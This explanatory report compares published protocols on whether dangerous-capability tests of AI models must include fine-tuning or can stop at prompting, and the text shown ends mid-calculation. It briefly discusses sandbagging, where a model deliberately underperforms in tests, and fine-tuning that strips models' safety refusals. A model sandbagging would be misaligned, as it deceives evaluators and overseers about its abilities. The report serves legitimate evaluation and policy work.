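# Should AI capability testing protocols require fine-tuning, or is prompting enough?

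## What is capability elicitation, and how does fine-tuning differ from prompting?

Before an AI company releases an advanced model, its own staff and sometimes outside evaluators test whether the model can do dangerous things, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The results influence whether the company releases the model and with what safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

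Capability elicitation is the work that testers do on a trained model to bring its measured performance closer to the best it can reach. This work matters because test results depend on the tester as well as the model. A vague question gets a worse answer than a precise one, and a model that can run code catches mistakes it would otherwise miss. Testers can improve the prompts or tools, or allow more attempts, without changing the model. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further. Testing protocols, the written procedures that evaluators follow, differ on whether testers must fine-tune or may stop at prompts and tools.

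Fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, whereas a prompt passes through the model without changing them. A language model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection between them. Developers first set the weights in pre-training, when the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other data. This produces a "base model", which the developer refines for use in post-training. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, its effects carry over into every later conversation.

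### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model that repairs a faulty program during a test has shown that it can repair that program. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats a test score as a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model scores zero whether it refused the request, needed information that the prompt left out, had no means of running the code, or was really unable to do the job.

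*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The released model scored 0.0 on a set of long-form questions about biological risk because it refused to answer them. After further training, it scored above the human expert baseline. The score rose partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at biology.

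A missing tool can make a test understate a model's capability just as much. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory error. Other researchers then built better software around the same model without changing its weights, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

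This asymmetry matters because safety decisions often depend on what a model failed to do. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe to release will often make an inability claim, arguing that the model cannot do the dangerous tasks because it failed them in testing. Under-elicitation, which is testing that reports less capability than the model could show with more effort, undermines this claim. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a statement about what a model can do describes only a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of the elicitation behind it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) says evaluators can either elicit until performance comes close to the model's ceiling or learn to extrapolate from the score to the ceiling, which in practice means adding a safety margin.

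Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can know they have found a model's full capabilities, since no principled method tells a tester that elicitation is complete. For misuse by people, however, they accept a lower standard, under which evaluators only need to be better at eliciting the model's dangerous capabilities than the people who might attack with it. Whether evaluators meet that standard depends on how their effort, skill and access compare with those of potential attackers.

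High scores can also be misleading. The International AI Safety Report notes that a model may have been trained on the test questions, in which case a high score partly measures memory. A model that solves 60 percent of a standard question set may also do better or worse on real tasks, because those don't come from a standard set.

### The methods, from prompts to training

Elicitation methods that change or inspect more of a model's internals need more access to it. With an ordinary interface, an evaluator sends text and reads the reply. A fine-tuning interface lets the evaluator submit training data while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Full weight access means holding the parameters or being able to train and inspect them freely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms black-box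 access for querying, grey-box access for a middle level that includes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and white-box access for full access to the model's internal states, with freedom to define the training objective.

| Method | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt design | The text that the model receives | Ordinary interface |
| Tools and scaffolds | The software around the model | Ordinary interface |
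| Repeated attempts and longer reasoning | The computation spent on each task | Ordinary interface |
| Helpful-only version | The weights, but the developer makes the change | Ordinary interface to a special version |
| Basic fine-tuning | The weights, towards general skills | Fine-tuning interface or weights, unless the developer has already done it |
| Task-specific fine-tuning by imitation | The weights, towards example solutions | Fine-tuning interface or weights |
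| Task-specific fine-tuning by reinforcement learning | The weights, towards high-scoring attempts | Fine-tuning interface that accepts a grader, or weights |

Researchers have tried most of these methods on program repair, a harmless task. Suppose a calendar program gives the wrong date in leap years. The model receives the code and a bug report and must write a patch. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) explains that SWE-bench, the benchmark that defined this kind of test, takes its problems from past changes to real software and counts a repair as successful if the patch passes a set of unit tests (small automatic checks on the code).

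The easiest improvement is a better prompt. The tester can ask the model to find the cause before it writes any code, or can show it a few completed repairs. Software can also search for the instructions and examples that work best, as *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes, but even this changes only the model's input.

With a prompt alone, the model has to write the patch without running the program. A scaffold is software that connects the model to tools and returns the results to it, so that it can work over many steps. Some scaffolds take the model through fixed stages of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. Others give it a command line and let it choose each action. The choice of scaffold can affect the score considerably. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), one model solved 41.9 percent of problems on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified with a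 scaffold named Agentless Mini, and 49.8 percent with another named OpenHands.

Those figures are averages over four attempts at each problem. Counting a problem as solved when at least one of the four attempts worked raised them to 55.2 and 64.2 percent. Someone still has to identify the attempt that worked, which is easy when tests can check a patch and much harder for a task such as writing a laboratory plan. In the harder cases, testers may take the most common answer or have a second model rate the candidates. Longer reasoning uses the extra computation within a single attempt. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the tester can often set how much reasoning it does.

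A helpful-only version of a model is one that the developer has trained to be useful but not to refuse harmful requests. A developer can leave the refusal training out, or undo it afterwards. Wallace and colleagues undid it in gpt-oss with a short stage of training that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on a general science benchmark held up. On the leap-year bug, a helpful-only version should do no better than the ordinary one, which had no reason to refuse. Using the helpful-only version would make a difference if the broken program were a tool for stealing passwords. An evaluator only needs to query a helpful-only version, which is why Charnock and colleagues list it under black-box access.

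Basic fine-tuning teaches a model general skills such as following instructions and using tools. A base model fresh from pre-training continues whatever text it receives, so it may well respond to a bug report by writing another one. Training on a broad range of instructions and tool commands fixes this without specifically teaching the model to repair programs. Developers already do this to nearly every model they sell, so requiring it adds little work for those models. The requirement matters more when evaluators receive an unfinished model or one that handles tools badly.

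### How task-specific fine-tuning works

Task-specific fine-tuning trains the model on tasks like those in the test. One way is imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning. The tester collects pairs, each made up of a prompt and a good response; here, a bug report and a correct patch. For every pair, the training program computes the probability that the model would have produced the good response and turns it into a penalty, the loss:

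$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{good response} \mid \text{prompt})$$

If the model gives a patch a probability of 1 percent, the loss is about 4.6; at 50 percent, it is about 0.7. The program then calculates which way to shift each weight to reduce the loss, shifts them all slightly, and repeats this over the whole collection. The collection can be small. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and mentions improvements with 50 to 100. Testers keep some problems out of the training set, because otherwise a model that had only memorised the patches would look skilled.

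The good responses can come from human experts, a stronger model, or the model's own attempts that passed the tests. Human examples are not always the best. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that AI agents often do well by methods no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants. A model trained to copy people might lose such habits and perform worse.

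Reinforcement learning requires a way to grade attempts, but no example solutions. In the cycle that OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes, the system samples several responses to each prompt, a grader scores them, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The Nemotron-Cascade 2 team trained on code repair in batches of 128 problems, with 16 attempts at each. Most of the problems had no environment for running the code, so a second model graded the attempts.

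OpenAI warns that the method cannot start improving a model with a success rate of 0 percent on a task, because there is nothing to reward. The Nemotron-Cascade 2 team had a milder form of this difficulty. Problems on which none of the 16 attempts earned more than half marks made the training unstable, so the team ignored them.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the mathematics behind this. Much reinforcement learning on language models rewards good responses but penalises drift away from the original model. If $p_0$ is the original probability of a response $y$, $R$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

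$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Reinforcement learning multiplies the model's existing odds of success. Suppose that one attempt in 100 fixes the leap-year bug, that a working patch earns a reward of 1 and any other patch 0, and that $\beta$ is 0.2. Training then raises the odds of a working patch by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, so a single attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time. A tester who instead samples the original model 100 times and runs the unit tests on each patch has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works. Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning can therefore lead to much the same finding when an ability is rare but present, provided that the tester can recognise a success. If the original probability is zero, this kind of training leaves it at zero.

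The method that helps most on real software repair tasks varies between studies. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, a better scaffold improved performance more than reinforcement learning did, while in *ExecCritic* (2026), a study of another repair agent, training improved performance more than feedback from software tests did.

Evaluators can fine-tune a model without owning a large computing cluster. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a commercial service, uses it to fine-tune open-weight models on the company's machines, with data and a loss function supplied by the customer. Access to fine-tuning is narrowing for closed models. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

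### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or create one?

One objection to task-specific fine-tuning is that it may teach the model the capability being tested. Li and Liu try to distinguish eliciting a capability from creating one by using "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a given budget of sampling and search. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and as creation if it adds new ones. They argue that knowing whether the training used imitation or reinforcement learning is not enough to tell which has happened. Imitation can add new knowledge if the examples contain it, and reinforcement learning may only make a rare behaviour more common.

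If the leap-year patch turned up once in 100 attempts before training, the later score is evidence about the original model. If the model could not write the program's language until it learned it from 10,000 examples, the score measures the model together with the examples. Evaluators may want to know both, since an attacker might have the same examples. The boundary between the two cases is also too vague to write into a rule as it stands. Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no unique estimator, and a behaviour that doesn't appear in 100 attempts may appear in 100,000.

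### Three demands under one name

People who call for "fine-tuning" in capability tests may want the model's refusals removed, fine-tuning for basic skills, or training on the dangerous task itself. These differ greatly in how much work they take. The developer can address refusals by lending evaluators a helpful-only version of the model, and has usually done the basic fine-tuning before testing begins. Training on the dangerous task requires suitable training data or a reliable grader, a separate set of test problems, and permission to change the model's weights.

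"Prompting alone" covers just as wide a range, from typing each question once into a chat window to weeks of engineering. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques such as command-line tools, agent scaffolds, choosing the best of many responses, and groups of model instances that criticise one another's work. None of the techniques it lists changes the model's weights. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that most of the enhancements they surveyed, some with fine-tuning and some without, improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

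Two evaluators can therefore seem to disagree while proposing the same test, because one calls it prompting and the other calls it fine-tuning, since it uses a helpful-only version. The substantive disagreement is about whether to train the model on the task, and how much weight to give the results. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* recommends fine-tuning on correct examples whenever possible. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, gives fine-tuning a smaller role. It treats the results as evidence that can corroborate the rest of the elicitation but has limited reliability. Redwood Research says that prompting a helpful-only version will probably be enough if the developer can show that the model is not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in the test).

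## What do the published protocols ask for?

Six published documents give instructions or advice on capability testing, and none requires task-specific fine-tuning in every case. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, asks for basic fine-tuning as a minimum. A US draft guide and a European code of practice list fine-tuning as one of several techniques. The other three mainly cover prompts, tools and how to run benchmarks.

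METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines focus on autonomous abilities, such as finishing long computer tasks without human help. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a draft guide from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, advises developers on preventing people from using their models to cause harm. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act.

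The UK protocol is a checklist that AISI wrote to standardise its own research teams' work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced another draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, for people who run benchmarks that a computer can score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the same kind of test. The network's members are the EU and nine countries, including the US and the UK.

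| Document | Task-specific fine-tuning | Helpful-only version | Weight access | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR guidelines | One option for fixing failures; only basic fine-tuning is a minimum | Not named; testers fix refusals or count them as successes | Not specified | Advice that METR calls informed guesses |
| NIST AI 800-1 (U.S. AI Safety Institute) | One recommended way to maximise performance | Developers should consider testing without safeguards | Developers should consider every level an attacker might have | Voluntary draft |
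| EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) | An example; matching the relevant attackers is a minimum | Where appropriate, if one exists | Gradients and other internals, where appropriate | Voluntary to sign; signatories commit to its measures |
| UK protocol (AISI) | Not among the techniques in the published summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Internal practice, offered to others |
| NIST AI 800-2 (NIST) | Not in NIST's announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Voluntary draft |
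| Network document (International Network) | Not covered | Testers record whether safeguards are on or off | Not covered | Best-practice advice |

### How much training METR asks for

METR asks for "at least basic finetuning" for following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal over many steps, so that clumsiness in these skills doesn't hide what the model can do. A new model should not be noticeably worse at these basics than earlier models were, and it should send commands in the format its tools accept. METR also asks testers to give the model a command line, room for step-by-step reasoning, and some way of handling tasks too long for it to take in at once.

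In METR's method, the tester improves the model and its scaffold on a set of practice tasks, then uses a separate test set for the final score. The tester sorts the failures by how easily more work would fix them. Further training is an option when the model still fails.

METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as when the scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Testers must correct these failures even when they appear in the final test. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Testers make a good-faith effort to fix real failures on the practice set by training the model or improving the scaffold, but any that remain in the final test count as failures.

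Some failures fall between these groups because a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. For example, checking every step may reduce mistakes, but the model can use up its text allowance before it finishes. METR lets testers fix these "tradeoffs" during the final test, or work on them during practice and then leave the remaining ones unfixed.

Task-specific fine-tuning is optional, since testers may improve the scaffold instead of training the model. They can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new causes of failure keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five biggest, although METR says testers should ideally do as much elicitation as possible.

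METR gives three reasons for active elicitation, and only one depends on attackers being able to train the model. That reason applies when the weights are public, stolen, or open to change by the developer's own staff. Another is that users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to set an upper limit on what they will find. Lastly, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes such cheating harder.

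METR's guidelines are detailed but tentative. When METR published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation using this method or tested experimentally whether the types of failure behave as it expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

The boundaries between the types are also uncertain. METR lists a model's habit of using only a few of its tools as a spurious failure, but lists poor choice of tools in general as a tradeoff. To help with such cases, it suggests that an attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure, and that the errors should mostly run in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard a task is would meet the second condition, but one that overestimates some tasks and underestimates others would not. Two careful testers could still classify the same transcript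 differently, and the choice affects both the score and how much training they attempt.

### Fine-tuning as an option in the US guide

Practice 4.1 of NIST AI 800-1 covers testing for dangerous capabilities before release. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers maximise the model's performance by adjusting prompts or scaffolding, by fine-tuning, or by "other means". Fine-tuning is one way to follow this recommendation.

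The next recommendation is that evaluators should account for any gap between their own effort or resources and those of a threat actor when they interpret the results. Suppose a team spends two weeks on prompts, while the attackers it has in mind could spend six months training the model. The team can follow this recommendation without fine-tuning, provided it treats a low score as weaker evidence of safety. The institute does not give a formula for the size of that adjustment.

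The institute also suggests that developers start with automated or otherwise inexpensive tests, then use more costly and precise measurements if the results are inconclusive or point to a possible risk. This saves money, but a model that scores low on the first tests because of a poor prompt might never reach the stage at which anyone considers fine-tuning it.

The appendices treat fine-tuning unevenly. The cyber misuse appendix defines elicitation as efforts to maximise performance through methods such as better prompts, better scaffolds or fine-tuning, and says the result should be comparable to how threat actors could use the model. It advises developers to try out scaffolds on a separate set of tasks, read transcripts to find the causes of failure, install tools such as debuggers, and estimate how much performance might improve after release. But it gives no corresponding advice on what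 data to train on or for how long.

In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the institute lists "fine-tuning on private datasets" among the abilities developers can use to judge a threat actor. It also warns that someone who stole the weights could train the model on biological data that the developer had deliberately left out. Yet its list of ways to augment a model for testing omits training and includes only retrieval of reference material, extra computation when answering, and access to tools. The list is open-ended and the general recommendation in Practice 4.1 still applies, so the omission is not a decision against fine-tuning. But a developer who worked only from the appendix could easily test the model as if attackers would never train it.

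### Examples and duties in the EU Code

Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires developers that have signed the Code to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art. These techniques must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers, for instance by sandbagging. The appendix gives examples of suitable methods, including adapting the scaffolding, tools and computation available at the time of the test, and "conducting fine-tuning and prompt engineering".

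An example in a legal text illustrates a duty without adding to it. A signatory therefore doesn't break the Code merely by never fine-tuning, but it has to show that its other techniques kept under-elicitation to a minimum. The Code's glossary supports this reading. It defines "including" as a word that introduces the minimum a term requires, and the drafters used a different word to introduce fine-tuning.

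Other parts of the appendix can still make fine-tuning necessary in practice, depending on the risk scenario. Directly after the examples, the appendix sets a requirement that signatories "will at least" match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, and its scenario involves a group able to train the model on laboratory protocols, prompting alone would fall short unless the developer could show that it drew out as much capability as that group could. If the scenario involves a novice who can only reach the model through a chat window, prompts and tools may be enough.

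The phrase "state of the art" could lead to the same result. The glossary defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. If leading evaluators routinely fine-tune models to test for a certain risk, a signatory will struggle to call its elicitation state of the art without doing the same.

In response, a developer could cite the recitals, the opening statements that guide the Code's interpretation. Under one recital, a less advanced method is acceptable where it can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk, and under another, assessment should be proportionate to the risk. This defence is plausible for a model clearly weaker than others already in wide use, but much less so for one close to a dangerous level of ability, where failing to elicit that ability by prompting rules out very little.

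The developer must also test the model in the way it expects people to use it, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools, even if no attacker is involved. If the developer plans to sell the model inside a coding agent, it should test the model inside a comparable agent.

### Refusals and helpful-only versions

METR goes furthest on refusals because it specifies the outcome. It classes ethical refusals as spurious failures that the tester has to correct, and it expects that a small amount of fine-tuning would remove them. It also lets the tester correct the score without changing the model, by counting refusals as successes. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 30, refuses 20 and fails 50 through faulty reasoning. Its raw score is 30 percent, and counting the refusals as successes raises it to 50 percent. If the tester instead removes the refusals and runs those 20 tasks again,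 the score will fall between the two. Counting refusals as successes takes almost no work, and it is cautious because the model would probably have failed some of the tasks it refused.

Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) entitles evaluation teams, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists", so developers need not build one for testing. The appendix partly makes up for this by requiring adequate engineering budgets and support, which must cover finding and fixing refusals that might artificially lower the results. After release, the Code also requires developers to give some independent external evaluators free access to the least restricted version of their most capable model on the market, unless the model counts as at least as safe as an accepted reference model.

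The US guide discusses unrestricted models in its advice on testing safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers test the model without safeguards, then with them, and then inside a finished product, to compare how much protection each layer adds. It also suggests giving vetted outside researchers access to versions with fewer safeguards. The institute asks developers only to "consider" these steps, which is weak wording even for a voluntary guide.

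The International Network asks testers only to document whether safeguards were on or off, justify that choice by the purpose of the test, and report any jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) they tried. The network concedes that no robust method exists for avoiding unintended refusals, and recommends reading the logs to catch them. Two evaluators could follow this advice and report very different scores for the same model. For example, a tester could comply by reporting the zero that gpt-oss scored because it refused and recording that safeguards were on, and readers could at least see from the record why the score was so low.

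### Access to the model's internals

The EU Code is the only one of the six documents that lists specific internal data for evaluators. Appendix 3.4 requires "adequate access to the model", including, as appropriate, the following:

- activations, the values that the network's units take as they process a text
- gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to each weight would alter the loss
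- logits, the raw scores from which the model chooses its next piece of text
- chains of thought, the model's written reasoning

To fine-tune a model, an evaluator needs access to its gradients, permission to change its weights, and a way to test the altered model. Samwald and colleagues do not list the last two separately. An evaluator could argue that the word "adequate" covers them, since access must be sufficient for the evaluations that the appendix describes, and fine-tuning is among its examples. A developer could reply that signatories to the Code are also supposed to consider the security risks of deeper access. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so the outcome would depend on whether a particular test needed fine-tuning.

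Evaluation teams must also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The text gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that is appropriate for most risks and methods. Because this is an example, a shorter period is not automatically a breach, but the developer would need a reason why it was enough.

Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators. Signatories must have them test the model in addition to their own staff, and must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. Signatories are exempt if the model is at least as safe as an accepted reference model, or if they search early and still cannot appoint anyone qualified, for instance after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

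In red-teaming, testers act as attackers trying to get past a model's safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guide asks developers to consider each level of access that a real attacker might have, from a limited interface to the model's code and weights, and to find the lowest level, if any, at which the red team succeeds. The institute also suggests giving a red team extra access if it has less time or money than real attackers. By that reasoning, evaluators might need the weights even if attackers would not have them.

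METR does not set terms of access, although its minimum assumes that either the developer or the tester can train the model.

### How much force the wording has

Only the EU Code has a direct link to a binding law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. The list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on elicitation.

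Samwald and colleagues state that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The version of the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer that skipped fine-tuning would risk a fine if its evaluation as a whole fell short of its duties under the Act, and the missing fine-tuning would be part of the evidence.

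The Code's reporting rules may have more everyday influence than the threat of a fine. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, a report that describes how it elicited the model in each relevant evaluation. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation, describe the access and resources the testers had, and compare the risk with safeguards to the risk with the model "fully elicited". A developer that leaves out fine-tuning would therefore find it hard to hide this from the regulator.

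The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls its guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, voluntary, and there is no penalty for not following them. It accepts that other practices may achieve the same objectives, and a developer that chooses one can document why it works at least as well. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) invited comments on the second draft until March 15, 2025, and a year later NIST's page still showed only a draft.

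NIST AI 800-2 is also voluntary. NIST released the initial draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. When the International Network published its document in July 2026, it still cited the initial draft. The network uses "should" throughout its advice and names no body to check whether anyone follows it. AISI wrote its protocol to make its own teams' experiments easier to reproduce and compare, though it encourages other evaluators to adopt similar practices. It treats the more creative parts of elicitation as norms that will change with experience.

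### Does the purpose of a test explain the split?

A test of worst-case misuse should elicit as much dangerous ability as a serious attacker could. A comparison of several models should treat them alike, so that differences in score reflect the models and not the testers' effort. If the documents that mention fine-tuning are meant for worst-case tests and those that leave it out are meant for comparisons, they do not really contradict one another.

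The International Network's document fits this explanation well. The network defines elicitation as bringing out abilities to a level relevant to what the test measures, and adds that this does not always mean looking for the upper bound. The document covers only existing evaluations with automatic scoring. It leaves out tests of safeguards, expert assessments and studies of how much a model helps human users, and for tests of AI agents the network refers readers mainly to other guides. These are the main methods for judging whether a model could help with an attack, so the document's lack of advice on training is weak evidence that the network's members consider training unnecessary for misuse tests.

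The EU and the US, both members of the network, have each endorsed different methods for different jobs. The EU's Code mentions fine-tuning, and the US draft guide on misuse recommends it as an option.

Comparing models is difficult even with prompting alone, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. The network insists that testers grade all models by the same criteria, but it allows them to vary the prompts when the goal is to learn what each model can do. Fine-tuning makes comparison harder, because a difference between two models' results could also come from the training data, the training method or how readily each model learns from them.

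Training also competes with testing for questions. The network suggests a few questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the total for a "tuning set" and 20 to 30 percent for the final evaluation. (The tuning in question is of prompts and settings, not of weights.) A benchmark of 200 questions might leave 50 for the final score. If a model answers 60 percent of those correctly, the standard error is

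$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 74 percent. With all 200 questions it would run from about 53 to 67 percent. An evaluator who also wanted to train the model would need yet another set of tasks, and METR recommends exactly that. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark would ease the problem, but many tests of dangerous abilities are small because experts have to write them.

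The EU Code provides the strongest support for the explanation because it applies different rules to the same developers for different tests. Samwald and colleagues require lighter checks, such as automated evaluations, at chosen points throughout a model's life, for example when training reaches a certain amount of computation. These checks need not follow the elicitation rules in Appendix 3. The full rules apply to the complete risk assessment that a developer must carry out at least before putting the model on the market.

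The UK protocol is an exception. It has a worst-case purpose, but no technique in its published summary changes the model's weights. AISI wants to test models at the upper limit of their abilities and says that avoiding underestimates of dangerous ones is a key priority. Its work covers cyber attacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, and it uses elicitation to estimate what different malicious actors could do. The summary's account of how these actors differ also leaves out changes to the weights. It lists their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject, and the computing power they have for demanding methods such as groups of models.

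Testers' access to models may explain the UK case better. The US misuse guide and the EU Code mainly address developers, who hold the weights and can train their models. AISI wrote for a government team that tests other organisations' models, and the network wrote for third-party evaluators, who can often use a model only through an interface. Both had reason to concentrate on techniques that these testers can use. NIST AI 800-2 is a mixed case because its listed readers include developers, outside evaluators and companies that deploy AI.

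Limited access and a milder purpose probably both help explain why some protocols don't require fine-tuning, but six documents are too few to separate the two explanations fully. The EU Code's exemption for lighter checks cannot be due to access, because the developer has the weights in either case. The UK protocol's omission of fine-tuning cannot be due to a milder purpose, but it may be due to limited access. If so, the omission does not reflect a judgement that prompting finds everything, and a developer with full control of its weights could not rely on the UK list to justify stopping at prompts.

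## Which attackers could fine-tune the model?

Prompting alone may be a fair test of a model if the people who might misuse it can't fine-tune it either. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says misuse risk depends on attackers' motives, resources and constraints as well as on the model. On this view, a test should give the model about as much help as a plausible attacker could. With less help, the test would miss real dangers, and with much more, it would measure dangers that no attacker could create. The EU Code and the US guide both ask developers to compare their elicitation with that of the relevant attackers.

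Under this argument from realism, whether testers should fine-tune depends on which threat actors can change the model's weights, and on how much money, data and skill those actors could put into fine-tuning.

### What each attacker can change

Five kinds of threat actor cover most of the ways to get access to a model. The pairings in the last column come from giving the tester the same powers as the attacker, and no protocol prescribes them.

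| Threat actor | What they can change | What holds them back | Elicitation that would represent them |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a closed model | Prompts, tools, scaffolds and number of attempts | The developer can watch, restrict or withdraw the service | Thorough prompting-only testing that allows for failed refusals |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The above, and the weights through training data that the provider accepts | The provider screens the data and keeps the weights | Fine-tuning through the same service, on a similar budget |
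| Thief of the weights | Everything about the model | Hardware, skill and the need for secrecy | Task-specific fine-tuning on a well-funded group's budget |
| Insider at the developer | From a few settings to the whole training process, depending on the job | Internal access controls and monitoring | The developer's own best effort, including task-specific fine-tuning |
| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Everything about the released model | Money, data and skill | Task-specific fine-tuning on several budgets, from a hobbyist's upwards |

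A closed model is one that people can use only through the developer's chat window or programming interface. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, the developer can see who is using the model and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. Prompting-only testing represents an attacker with only this access well if the tester works as hard as the attacker would and accounts for refusals that a jailbreak would get past.

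Customers of a fine-tuning service can go further. *Illusory Safety* (2025), a paper from the safety research group FAR.AI, reports tests on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that customers could fine-tune at the time. Fine-tuning removed the models' guardrails without making their answers worse, despite the companies' moderation systems. The models are now old, and the result concerns refusals, so it doesn't show how much new skill a customer could add. There are also fewer such customers now that OpenAI has closed self-serve fine-tuning. A developer can rule them out as attackers by not selling fine-tuning for its most capable models.

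Someone who steals a model's weights has the same control over it as someone who downloads an open-weight model, but the stolen model may be better than any open one. The thief also needs somewhere other than a commercial host to run it, because the host might report them. A group that can break into a well-guarded company can probably afford a large training run, so a small fine-tuning experiment may understate what the group could do.

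Insiders' access varies most. Some employees can use internal versions of the model but can't train them, and those versions can be unusually permissive. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside evaluation of an unreleased variant of OpenAI's flagship model that had no biological safeguards. An employee with access to such a variant wouldn't need fine-tuning to remove biological refusals. A researcher who can start training runs may also have the company's data, code and computers. Outside evaluators can't match those resources, so only the developer can run a test that represents such a researcher.

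Anyone from a student to a state laboratory can download open weights, and the publisher can't recall them. One skilled person can also adapt a model and pass it on to many unskilled people. In a pilot test of terrorist misuse, the Combating Terrorism Center found almost no guardrails on modified open-weight models. Open-weight models are the clearest case for including fine-tuning in a capability test, and OpenAI accepted this reasoning when, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, it trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as it could.

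### The case against a general requirement

Most people who might misuse a closed model will only prompt it. If evaluators fine-tune that model on dangerous tasks and report the result as its risk, they describe an attack that these users can't carry out. A developer might then delay a useful model, or restrict access for biologists and security staff with good reasons to use it, because of a capability that almost no customer could elicit.

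A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse a closed model. Of these, 990 can only prompt it, and each has a 0.01 percent chance of getting seriously harmful help. The other ten have found some way to train it, and each has a 1 percent chance. The expected number of successes is

$$990 \times 0.0001 + 10 \times 0.01 \approx 0.2$$

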